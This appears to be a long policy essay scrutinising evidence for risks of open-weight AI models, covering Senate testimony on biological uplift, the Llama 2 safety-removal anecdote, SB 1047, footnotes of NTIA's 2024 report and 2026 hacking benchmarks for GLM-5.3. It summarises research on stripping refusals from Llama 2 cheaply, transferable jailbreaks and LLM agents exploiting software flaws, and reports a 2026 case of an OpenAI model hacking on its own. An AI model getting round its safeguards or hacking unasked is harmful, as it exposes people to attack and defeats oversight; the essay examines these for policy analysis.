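VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* quotes open-source experts who saw the letter as a threat to their community. But most of the letter consists of questions a legislator should ask, such as how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered letting them use the model without downloading it. The senators gave Meta nine days to answer.

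### Amodei's forecast

The witnesses at the July hearing were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei spent most of his time on biology. Over six months, he said, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could teach people things about making biological weapons that they can't find on Google or in textbooks. He said it could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". He then extrapolated two to three years ahead.

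Anthropic had not published the study. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He said the officials and research institutes Anthropic had briefed all found the results "disquieting", but he did not describe in detail what they had seen. He also pointed to similar concerns in the March Senate testimony of RAND's chief executive, so one witness's testimony became a source for another's.

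His forecast became stronger between his written statement and the end of the hearing. The spoken versions are from the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

| Where | How Amodei put it |
|---|---|
| Written statement | A "substantial risk" that AI will fill in all the missing pieces, if nobody puts suitable guardrails in place; this "could greatly widen" the range of people able to attack |
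| Opening remarks | The same "substantial risk", without the condition about guardrails, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" |
| Answer about countermeasures | The biological risks are "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" |
| Final recommendation | Congress should aim for "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", or "we're going to have a really bad time" |

A "substantial risk" might mean a one-in-five chance, while "likely" normally means more than half. People often speak loosely under questioning, so the written statement is the fairest version to hold Amodei to, but a journalist could accurately quote any of the four versions. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements beforehand, opened the hearing by saying that some witnesses expected "some of the biological, most severe dangers" in two years. Amodei had written only that there was a substantial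 risk of them in two to three years.

Amodei called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation", and he explained part of it in his written statement. He measured a model's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply that power was growing between about 5.7-fold (2 × 1.41 × 2) and 20-fold (5 × 2 × 2) a year.

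Over the forecast period, training could grow by a factor of anywhere from about 32 (two years at the low rate) to 8,000 (three years at the high rate). A reader who knew the exact factor would still need to know how much that growth improves a model's ability to help with biology, which only the unpublished study could have shown.

In more than two hours of hearing, no senator asked how many experts had taken part in Anthropic's test, what they had compared the model with or how they had scored its answers. Blumenthal came closest. He contrasted Anthropic's "world-class" experts with another company that, as he recalled from a conversation with Amodei, had basically used graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei broadly agreed but warned that a test can look reliable and later turn out not to be, and no senator followed up by asking about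 Anthropic's own test.

Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so that senators could send written questions. The printed volume's table of contents lists the three prepared statements and a newspaper article that Hawley submitted, but no written answers.

The window Amodei gave ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and the evidence from that period is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards in 2025 because of biological risks, and models helped novices a great deal in the 2026 computer-based trial. But hardly any novices finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial, so the models had not filled in "all the missing pieces" for beginners, and laboratory experience still seems to be one of them.

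Amodei was therefore largely right about information, but nobody has shown that models enable many more people to carry out an attack. His forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he never said how large a "substantial" risk is. The written version applies only to models without guardrails. Developers added guardrails to closed models, so the absence of a wave of attacks doesn't refute it. Open-weight models without refusals are the case he described, and researchers have yet to run the trial that would test it.

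### What the same hearing heard about open models

Near the end, Blumenthal asked about open models. Amodei's answer was more careful than his forecast. He said the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that smaller and medium-sized models might well do more good than harm. He was worried about much larger ones because, as he correctly noted, developers lose control over a model once they release its weights.

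Bengio told the senators that someone with a released model could cheaply retrain it for a task such as trolling. He gave no source, but the Llama 2 preprints soon supported his claim. He proposed that governments stop companies from releasing more large models. He also repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs, a comparison Blumenthal called "apt". Russell compared open release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. These analogies assume that the model is as dangerous as a bomb, which is the claim that needs evidence.

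All three witnesses on the panel were worried about open release, and none worked for a company that released large open models. A witness from Meta could have asked Amodei the questions about his study that the senators didn't ask.

Witnesses can correct a senator even when they agree with one another. When Blumenthal said that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and that all three witnesses agreed it was not decades off, Bengio answered that it might take a few years but could also take a couple of decades.

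### Harris, Zuckerberg and Llama 2

On 13 September 2023, more than 20 technology executives, researchers and campaigners met senators at a private forum in the Capitol complex. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against the harms of social media and AI, told them about an experiment with Llama 2. No transcript is public, so the main records of the exchange are two news reports that rely on people who were in the room.

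According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald, Harris said that his team had removed Meta's safety controls with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI* (Hays and Metzger, 2023) drew on accounts from two senators and another person. In this version, Harris's engineers took the model for a "test drive" and got a detailed guide to making anthrax "after some prompting". Zuckerberg said that such guides were on YouTube. Harris denied this and said that no video would give as much detail or guidance as the model did.

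The two versions describe different experiments. Removing the controls suggests fine-tuning, while prompting suggests a jailbreak. The senators would have learned nothing specific to open release from a jailbreak.

Harris was right about the safety controls. Lermen et al. and Gade et al. reported the next month that they had removed the refusals from Llama 2 models for less than $200. Harris's price was four times as high, so he almost certainly did not exaggerate how cheap it was.

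Nobody outside his team can check the part about the weapon. Neither news report mentions a specialist who tested whether the instructions were correct or complete, and publishing them for others to check would have been irresponsible. Amodei's testimony two months earlier is a reason for doubt. He told senators that the AI tools of the day filled in some of the difficult steps, but unreliably. Commenting on a repost of the article by Hays and Metzger, one reader argued from this that if Anthropic's much stronger models couldn't give reliable instructions, Llama 2 almost certainly couldn't either. The reader allowed for one exception, which was that the instructions might already be all over the internet, but in that case the model added little.

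That is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. Another commenter replied that a model that gathers scattered instructions in one place is still worrying, because the user no longer has to find the pieces and judge which are reliable. The argument also relies on Amodei's unpublished study, which a third commenter considered only moderate evidence.

Zuckerberg's reply was no easier to check. He had raised the right question, since the marginal risk depends on what people can find without the model. But neither he nor Harris offered a comparison between people with Llama 2 and people with a search engine. Meta said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that it had tested whether its models could help people produce weapons, and that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". If the mitigation was refusal training, it was what Harris said his team had removed. Two people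 familiar with Meta told Hays and Metzger that such answers were to be expected from any large model whose developer hadn't deliberately restricted it.

Zuckerberg's prepared speech also didn't mention that users can remove a model's safeguards. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he told the senators that Meta builds safeguards into its models through testing and fine-tuning, and that cloud companies add filters to the versions "most people will actually use". Both statements may be true, but a senator would also want to know about the people who use the other versions.

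The format made it hard for anyone to press either man. Senator Chuck Schumer moderated the three-hour morning session, and individual senators could not ask questions, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren. One senator told Hays and Metzger that the clash was one of the few moments that caught people's attention, and that the meeting "moved right along" to the next speaker. It would have helped more to ask one follow-up question about who had checked the instructions, and against what, than to hear another speech.

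One participant, Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji, did talk about how to read test results. She told the forum that GPT-4's good score on the medical school entrance exam doesn't make it fit for use in medicine. The same caution applies when a model's answer looks like instructions for a weapon, because the instructions may not work.

Harris discussed the forum in *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode dated 18 September. On the episode's page, his organisation corrected him on a different point. He had said that GPT-3 couldn't find security flaws in code, when it could. Listeners could catch that mistake because the episode was public, but nobody outside the room could check what was said at the forum.

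### Amodei on DeepSeek

In early February 2025, Amodei made another claim based on unpublished tests, this time about a competitor, on the podcast *ChinaTalk*. He said Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's model would give out rare information relevant to biological weapons. He said the model had done worse than practically any other the company had tested and had nothing to block such answers. He did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet, but he thought they might be soon.

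Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had used or how the other models had scored, so readers can't check the ranking. The general finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak has much better support, from the jailbreak results Cisco had published a few days earlier and from CAISI's tests later that year, though neither used Anthropic's questions. Amodei also had an interest beyond selling a rival product, since he had published an essay in late January supporting strict controls on exports of AI chips to China.

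His second point separates weak safeguards from dangerous capability, and anyone who repeats the claim should include it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 came closer than any of these exchanges to turning such claims into law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

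The most important rule for open weights kept the original developer responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A developer that relied on refusal training would therefore have had to plan for someone removing it for a few hundred dollars. The Llama 2 preprints were good evidence for that concern.

They were not evidence that the covered models would be dangerous, because Llama 2 was far too small for the bill to cover. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text. Meta trained the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, on two trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10^23 calculations (6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12)), less than 1% of the bill's threshold. Even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model Meta had released by then, took a little over a third of the threshold, since Meta reported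 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. Supporters of the bill, including Bengio and Russell, were again asking legislators to act on a forecast about later models.

The bill also included a version of the marginal risk test. Harm didn't count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a model the bill covered. If Zuckerberg was right that the information was already on the internet, this exception would have protected Meta. A developer or a court would still have had to compare the model's output with what an ordinary person could find, and neither he nor Harris had made that comparison.

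Some objections to the bill were overstated too. In August 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that the shutdown rule, which she called a "kill switch", would make programmers afraid to build on open models because someone might delete them. By then, Wiener had amended the bill so that the rule covered only copies under the developer's control, not those on other people's computers. Li made a much stronger argument when she warned more broadly that developers might stop releasing weights if they were responsible for other people's modifications, but this was a forecast, and there was no experience of such a law to test it against.

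Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size regardless of how they were used, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

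That phrase requires evidence about where AI is heading as well as what it can do today. Amodei gave the Senate such a forecast in 2023, but without the data, so a governor could hardly have relied on it. Newsom's warning about small models was also a forecast, and he cited no study for it. The warning was a reasonable criticism of the threshold, since training cost is only a rough guide to danger. But it doesn't follow that the largest models needed no rules, and anyone who quotes the veto as a finding that the risks were unproven is reading too much into it.

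### A shutdown bill in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model acting on its own carried out a hack. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that the bill that followed would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This time, Congress had an actual incident as evidence of the danger and did not have to rely on a forecast.

But OpenAI was running the model itself, so the hack is evidence about a closed developer's control over its own system and only weak evidence about the risk that open release adds. A shutdown order also works best when the model runs on one company's servers, because it would not stop private copies of an open model. A witness who cites the hack as a reason to restrict open weights would need separate evidence that an open model could do the same.

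The bill to promote American open models, which also advanced in 2026, would have the government publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Officials would need test results for this, and the obvious source is CAISI. The Commerce Secretary had already used CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek to issue a more general warning than the results supported.

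## Checking the notes of an agency report

The Commerce Department also produced the main federal report on open weights, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). People who quote a government report to a committee rarely have to defend it, as they might with a preprint. The NTIA report's footnotes list the sources the officials relied on, so anyone can look them up.

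### What NTIA had to decide

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about models with widely available weights, report to the president on their benefits and risks, and recommend policies. NTIA, an agency in the department that deals mostly with broadband and radio spectrum, did the work. It received 332 comments, held two public events, and based its findings largely on this feedback, so its report is a review of other people's evidence and opinions rather than an experiment.

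The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion weights. It acknowledged that this left out many capable open models, and that newer small models may match older large ones.

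NTIA concluded that the evidence could not definitively show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. The second half of that finding would have held whatever the evidence, because no study of existing models could prove that restrictions will never be appropriate. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting them later.

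### When a risk counts as marginal

NTIA considered only marginal risks and benefits, an approach that commenters generally supported. It set three conditions for a risk to count:

1. It is greater with open models than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

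Suppose a committee worries that a future open model will find security flaws in hospital software. The worry fails the first condition if a closed model will find such flaws for any customer. It fails the second if attackers can find them with a free scanning program, and the third if people have already downloaded an open model that finds them equally well.

The third condition matters mostly for policies that restrict release, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. A rule requiring hospitals to update their software faster could be worthwhile even if a new model did not increase the danger.

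NTIA admitted that current evidence makes it hard to assess risks that meet all three conditions. A full test would compare a new open model with closed models, ordinary tools and older open models. In its notes on public safety risks, NTIA cites the RAND trial by Mouton and colleagues more than any other source, but that trial compared models only with the internet.

### The claim that no model offers uplift

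NTIA's chapter *Public Safety* reports that some experts fear untraceable copies of open models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the models become better laboratory assistants. It then states that "[n]o current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" relative to the internet. That sentence is easy to quote and appears to settle one of the main questions in the dispute.

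The only footnote to NTIA's claim that no model offers uplift, number 49, contains no evidence for it. In the note, NTIA offers "one counterpoint", Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and cites a DeepMind web page. So NTIA's only source for the claim is one that it thought counted against it. But NTIA doesn't explain how predicting protein shapes would help anyone make a weapon, so the note doesn't show that the claim is false either.

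A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had written that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can find through closed models and search engines. If that is unclear, NTIA could not know that open models offer no uplift over the internet, so the earlier sentence is more reliable.

The unqualified statement covers every model available in July 2024, four kinds of weapon and every stage from design to use. It also rules out even a small uplift. Supporting it would take large trials on each kind of weapon, with results precise enough to rule out all but a trivial effect.

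NTIA may have had the RAND trial in mind, since it cites the trial in the next two notes that concern evaluations and laboratory work. But the trial could have supported only a much narrower claim:

- The two models in the trial were about a year old when NTIA published. Mouton and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or models without guardrails, which are the main concern with open release.
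- They studied only plans for biological attacks, so the trial is no evidence about laboratory work or about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- They could have detected a difference of about one point on their nine-point scale, but not a smaller one.

Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would have needed ten times as many teams for the 0.22-point difference they saw to be statistically significant, but this estimate is too low. Their t-value, which compares the difference with the variation between teams, was 0.49 and would have to reach about 1.96. The t-value grows with the square root of the number of teams, so the trial would have needed (1.96 ÷ 0.49)² = 16 times as many, or 192 teams instead of 12.

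They were frank about these limits, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But the key findings at the front of their report are less cautious than the conclusion. In the conclusion, they write that they "did not identify any substantial advantage" from using a model, while in the key findings they write that the results suggest models "do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning. NTIA's sentence makes a stronger and broader claim, because it omits "substantially" and isn't limited to biology or planning.

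Other evidence available to NTIA pointed to at least a possible uplift. OpenAI's trial, published six months earlier, had found a small improvement that was not statistically significant. NTIA does not cite it in notes 33 to 64, which cover the risks to public safety. The GovAI paper on open-sourcing, which NTIA cites in three of the notes, also used Anthropic's 2023 statement that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker. NTIA had good reason to give little weight to a statement based on unpublished data, but not to write as if nobody had reported any uplift.

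The agency could defensibly have written that two public trials had compared language models with the internet on written tasks related to biological attacks, that neither had found a statistically significant difference, and that both were too small to rule one out. That wording is harder to quote, but it still gives legislators a reason to hesitate before restricting open models.

Anyone who quotes the original sentence today should at least give its date, because newer models gave novices a large uplift in the 2026 computer-based trial.

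### Sound claims with the wrong source

Several of NTIA's other claims are right, or at least plausible, but the cited sources don't support them. In note 38, for example, NTIA cites the RAND trial for the point that the authorities may struggle to monitor people who modify an open model privately. That is true, but Mouton and colleagues did not study it. The closest they come is advice to monitor future developments in the technology, which is a different kind of monitoring. NTIA also cites page 19 of a comment by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights non-profit.

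In note 41, NTIA writes that a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 also works on GPT-4 and Claude, and it cites the GovAI paper. The experiment was by Zou and colleagues, who developed their transferable prompts on two other open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried them on other models, including Llama 2. Saying that the method works on both GPT-4 and Claude also leaves out a large difference, since the attacks succeeded on nearly half of the requests to GPT-4 but only about 2% of those to Claude 2.

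NTIA knew of the original paper, since note 72 cites it for the claim that open models could strengthen cyber defence. The paper reports an experiment on jailbreaking chatbots, which does not show this. The error favours openness, while the one in note 41 makes open models look slightly worse.

The claim that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards has better support. NTIA supports it with the GovAI paper and *BadLlama*, the 2023 preprint by Gade and colleagues. NTIA also cites a 2005 article by Boulanger in the *IBM Systems Journal* on the reliability of open-source and proprietary software. It is the only one of the three sources from an academic journal, but it appeared 17 years before ChatGPT and can't show that anyone can remove a chatbot's refusals.

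In note 33, NTIA correctly repeats the estimate by Gade and colleagues in *BadLlama* that removing the model's refusals cost less than $200. But NTIA attaches the note to a broader claim, that people could build on open models to "create more dangerous systems". *BadLlama* did not measure how much harm anyone could do with the modified model.

Public comments need the same check. NTIA writes that misuse of biological design tools (AI systems for designing things such as proteins) could create new information, whereas language models spread what already exists. It cites a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but the quoted passage says that less than a month after the release of a biological model called Evo, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses. This suggests that users can add abilities that a developer left out, which is a good argument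 about open weights but a different one from NTIA's claim about new information.

Claims that make the danger look smaller can have equally thin support. NTIA cites the RAND trial for the point that making a weapon takes laboratory skill and equipment as well as information. Mouton and colleagues said that laboratory work would probably be harder than planning, but they had not tested this. They credited a related point to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had told a Senate forum that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. The title of Ng's statement included the phrase "Vastly Overhyped Fears of Catastrophe". The 2026 laboratory trial, in which hardly any novices finished the core tasks, is much better evidence for NTIA's point.

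### A hacking test that every open model failed

NTIA writes that fine-tuning existing models on hacking tasks could help attackers, especially those who already have plenty of data to train on. In note 53 it cites a preprint by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known security flaw that some users have not yet fixed.

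Fang and colleagues collected 15 such flaws and reproduced them on isolated computers. They gave ten language models the same tools, including web search, and a published description of each flaw. Each model had five attempts per flaw.

| Model | Flaws exploited at least once in five attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 0 of 15 | 0% |
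| Eight open models | 0 of 15 each | 0% |

Fang and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for hacking, so their experiment is not evidence for NTIA's claim. The claim may still be right, and NTIA says only that "it is possible", but the reader gets the impression that someone has tested it.

The experiment does offer reassurance about whether open models help attackers. None of the eight open models exploited a single flaw, even when given a description of it. NTIA left this out, although it would have been useful to anyone arguing against restrictions. One of the eight was Mixtral 8x7B, which NTIA names elsewhere in the report as a dual-use foundation model.

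With only 15 flaws in the test, each model that scored zero could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%. Fang and colleagues thought the open models failed because they used the tools badly, a weakness that later models might not share.

The result for GPT-4 also needs careful reading, because without the descriptions it exploited only one of the 15 flaws. It was much better at using known flaws than at finding them. One figure in the preprint must also be wrong. Fang and colleagues report that without the descriptions GPT-4 identified 33.3% of the flaws, which is five of the 15, and 55.6% of the 11 that became public after its training data ended. Even if all five were among those 11, the rate would be only 45.5%. Five out of nine is 55.6%, so they may have divided by the wrong number.

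Rohlf (2024), a security specialist, publicly criticised the preprint in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* three months before NTIA cited it. He found working attack code online for 11 of the flaws, linked from the US government's database. GPT-4 could search the web, so he thought it had probably found and adapted existing code instead of working out the attacks itself. Nobody could check this because Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompts, code and the model's outputs, though they offered the prompt on request.

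This is a serious objection to the word "autonomously", but it doesn't make the result meaningless. The other nine models had the same web access and still failed, so GPT-4 was doing something they couldn't. A criminal also gains from a tool that quickly puts existing code to use. Rohlf also went beyond the evidence when he wrote that language models could help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers, since he gave no measurement of either.

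Note 55 has a similar omission. NTIA quotes *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), an earlier preprint by the same group, and correctly says that its evidence concerns "some closed-weight" models. GPT-4 hacked 73% of the test websites, GPT-3.5 hacked 7%, and the open models hacked none. NTIA omits the result for open models, though the note supports a sentence about attacks that use them.

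The 2026 tests of Kimi K3 showed that both experiments are far out of date, so these zeros are not reliable evidence about current open models.

### Llama 2 and the stolen logins

NTIA's strongest-sounding example of harm from an open model is a real crime. NTIA writes in the main text that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials, but in note 55 it writes that Llama 2 "has already helped" them. Both versions are based on the same ZDNET article, *Cybercriminals are using Meta's Llama 2 AI, according to CrowdStrike* (2024), about the security company CrowdStrike's annual threat report.

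CrowdStrike's analysts examined a script that a criminal group called Scattered Spider had used against a North American financial firm. They thought the script resembled the output of models such as ChatGPT, and that its layout matched that of code written by the largest Llama 2 model. They had not caught anyone using Llama 2, and concluded only that the group "likely relied on an LLM" (a large language model). This evidence supports the wording "may have helped" but not "has already helped".

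The description of the stolen data also changed as the story spread. According to CrowdStrike, the script downloaded users' "immutable IDs", which identify accounts but are not passwords. ZDNET called them login credentials, and so did NTIA.

NTIA presents the case as an example of how attackers could use open models to make malware, including viruses and ransomware. In CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report* (2024), however, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the company had occasionally seen criminals experiment with AI, but "not in malware code writing or exploit development". His example was a request for a script to list account IDs. CrowdStrike's report also said that generative AI was "rarely observed" supporting such attacks in 2023. The ZDNET article contains a similar caveat, so NTIA could have included it without consulting another source.

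Even if the group did use Llama 2, the case would not meet NTIA's first condition for a marginal risk, because a closed model can also write a short administrative script and neither article gives any sign that Llama 2 did it better.

### The notes side by side

The table covers 16 of the 32 notes numbered 33 to 64. Five of the others only define terms. The remaining 11 include some background reading and commenters' opinions, and each would need the same check before anyone relied on it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's cybersecurity agency.

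| Note | Claim | Source | Review status in July 2024 | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Removing Llama 2's safeguards costs under $200 | Gade and colleagues | Preprint | Yes, as the team's own estimate |
| 37 | People with the weights can strip out safeguards | Gade and colleagues; GovAI; Boulanger | Preprint; institute's paper on a preprint site; journal article | Yes, except for Boulanger |
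| 38 | Private modifications are hard to monitor | Mouton and colleagues; CDT | RAND's own review; public comment | Not the RAND trial, which did not study this |
| 39 | Fine-tuning can get around closed models' safeguards | Zhan and colleagues | Peer-reviewed conference paper since June 2024; NTIA cites the 2023 version | Yes |
| 40 | Closed developers' countermeasures don't work reliably on open models | GovAI | Institute's paper on a preprint site | Yes, but by argument, not experiment |
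| 41 | A jailbreak for Llama 2 works on GPT-4 and Claude | GovAI, reporting Zou and colleagues | Preprint, cited second-hand | Partly; the prompts came from other models and rarely worked on Claude 2 |
| 43 | Models can supply existing information and act as chemistry experts; users can fine-tune open ones | Mouton and colleagues | RAND's own review | Only the part about existing information |
| 44 | It is unclear how open models compare with closed ones and search engines | Mouton and colleagues | RAND's own review | Partly; the trial did not compare open with closed |
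| 46 | Biological design tools could create new information | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Public comment | Not in the passage quoted |
| 49 | No current model offers uplift over the internet | Google DeepMind | Company web page | No |
| 51 | Earlier tests may not cover all models | Mouton and colleagues | RAND's own review | Yes |
| 52 | Making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and equipment | Mouton and colleagues | RAND's own review | Yes, but as a remark, not a finding |
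| 53 | Fine-tuning models for hacking could help attackers | Fang and colleagues | Preprint | No |
| 55 | Attackers could automate hacking; Llama 2 "has already helped" them | *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*; ZDNET; NCSC | Preprint; news article; government assessment | For closed models only; too strong on Llama 2 |
| 59 | Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers | ZDNET | News article about a company's report | Yes |
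| 61 | The added cyber risk varies with the attack and the attacker | NCSC | Government assessment | Yes |

Across all 32 notes, NTIA cites 27 different sources, 11 of them as preprints. It labels seven of these as from arXiv and one as from a similar site for the social sciences, and gives no place of publication for the other three. It also cites three papers from reviewed journals or conferences and one law review article, so it cites nearly three quarters of the academic papers as preprints. Some of the 11 had passed peer review by July 2024. The paper by Zhan and colleagues, for example, had appeared at a conference that June, and *Self-Destructing Models* by Henderson and colleagues, cited in note 36, had appeared at another in 2023.

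Readers who trusted only the three papers that NTIA cites from journals or conferences would have learned little about open language models. One is Boulanger's article on software, another is about predicting the structure of biological molecules, and the third is about privacy. The RAND report was also carefully reviewed, and it thanks three outside or internal experts by name for their peer reviews. But NTIA cited it for a point about monitoring that it does not address, while the *BadLlama* preprint did support the price that NTIA took from it. The most common problem in these notes is a mismatch between the claim and the source, which peer review of the source could not have prevented.

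### Whether the errors changed the conclusion

The errors probably did not change NTIA's conclusion that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions. Some of that evidence is even weaker than it appeared. Correcting the claims about fine-tuning and Llama 2 would have slightly weakened the case for restricting open models. Correcting the sentence about uplift would have removed one reason to think restrictions were unnecessary, but it would not have proved that open models are dangerous.

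NTIA also treated that claim as unsettled. In the next paragraph, it asks for more research on the same question, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been sure that no model offered any uplift.

The errors matter more when people quote single sentences from the report. An advocate of open release can quote the government as saying that no model offers uplift, and an opponent can quote it as saying that Llama 2 has already helped criminals. Both quotations would be accurate, but the notes don't adequately support either claim.

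### What became of the monitoring plan

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits. Officials would then compare the results with thresholds and restrict access to models if necessary. They would also watch for early warning signs, especially in the best closed models, because open models were likely to reach similar abilities "within months or years".

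NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* took that estimate from public comments. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Meta said no general estimate was possible.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for NTIA's report, on 20 January 2025, about six months after the report came out. The report was only advice, so there was nothing in it to repeal. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration encouraged the release of open-weight models, asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them, and gave CAISI the job of testing advanced models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks.

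Other bodies have since done some of the monitoring that NTIA proposed. CAISI has tested several leading Chinese open-weight models, and in 2026 UK AISI measured the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which is much firmer evidence than the commenters' estimates. But officials can't tell when to act just by comparing models. They would also need the other part of NTIA's plan, a threshold set in advance, so that a test result leads to a decision rather than just another argument about what it means.

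## Following the claims about GLM-5.3 into a congressional report

When NTIA wrote its report in 2024, few people had tested how much an open-weight model could help a hacker. Between August and October 2026, at least six organisations published results on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and on 20 November two House committees relied on some of them in a joint report. The model's developer calls itself Z.ai abroad and Zhipu in China, and the committees use the Chinese name.

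Most of the argument concerns exploits, working code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Several testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs websites' code in Chrome and some other browsers. The model writes an exploit and submits it to a scoring tool, which runs it and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves, according to a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI had already used the benchmark on Kimi K3. They published that assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights, so officials could in principle have acted on it.

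### What Z.ai announced

On 14 August, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

Axios also reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's launch post, which the business news site KrASIA quotes, used the phrase "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". Researchers usually call an ability emergent when it appears without deliberate training, so the phrase makes the hacking skill sound more accidental than it was.

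Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double that of its previous model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) repeats both GLM-5.3 scores, along with a claim that Z.ai and a group of Chinese universities and security firms had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects.

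Z.ai classed 1,097 of the flaws as medium-to-high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), so more than half were less serious. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws another model or an ordinary scanning program would have found. SC Media also reports that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

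Z.ai had good commercial reasons to publicise high scores. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money, as CAISI noted in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. Even the delay was good publicity, because it made the model look powerful and the company responsible.

After the delay, Z.ai released the model's 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them for almost any purpose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells a competing product, responded to the launch on 17 August with a warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best available.

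### CAISI's assessment and a joint advisory

CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The government's ExploitBench score for the model was about 9.8 points out of 16, higher than Z.ai's figure of 54.4%, which is equivalent to 8.7 points.

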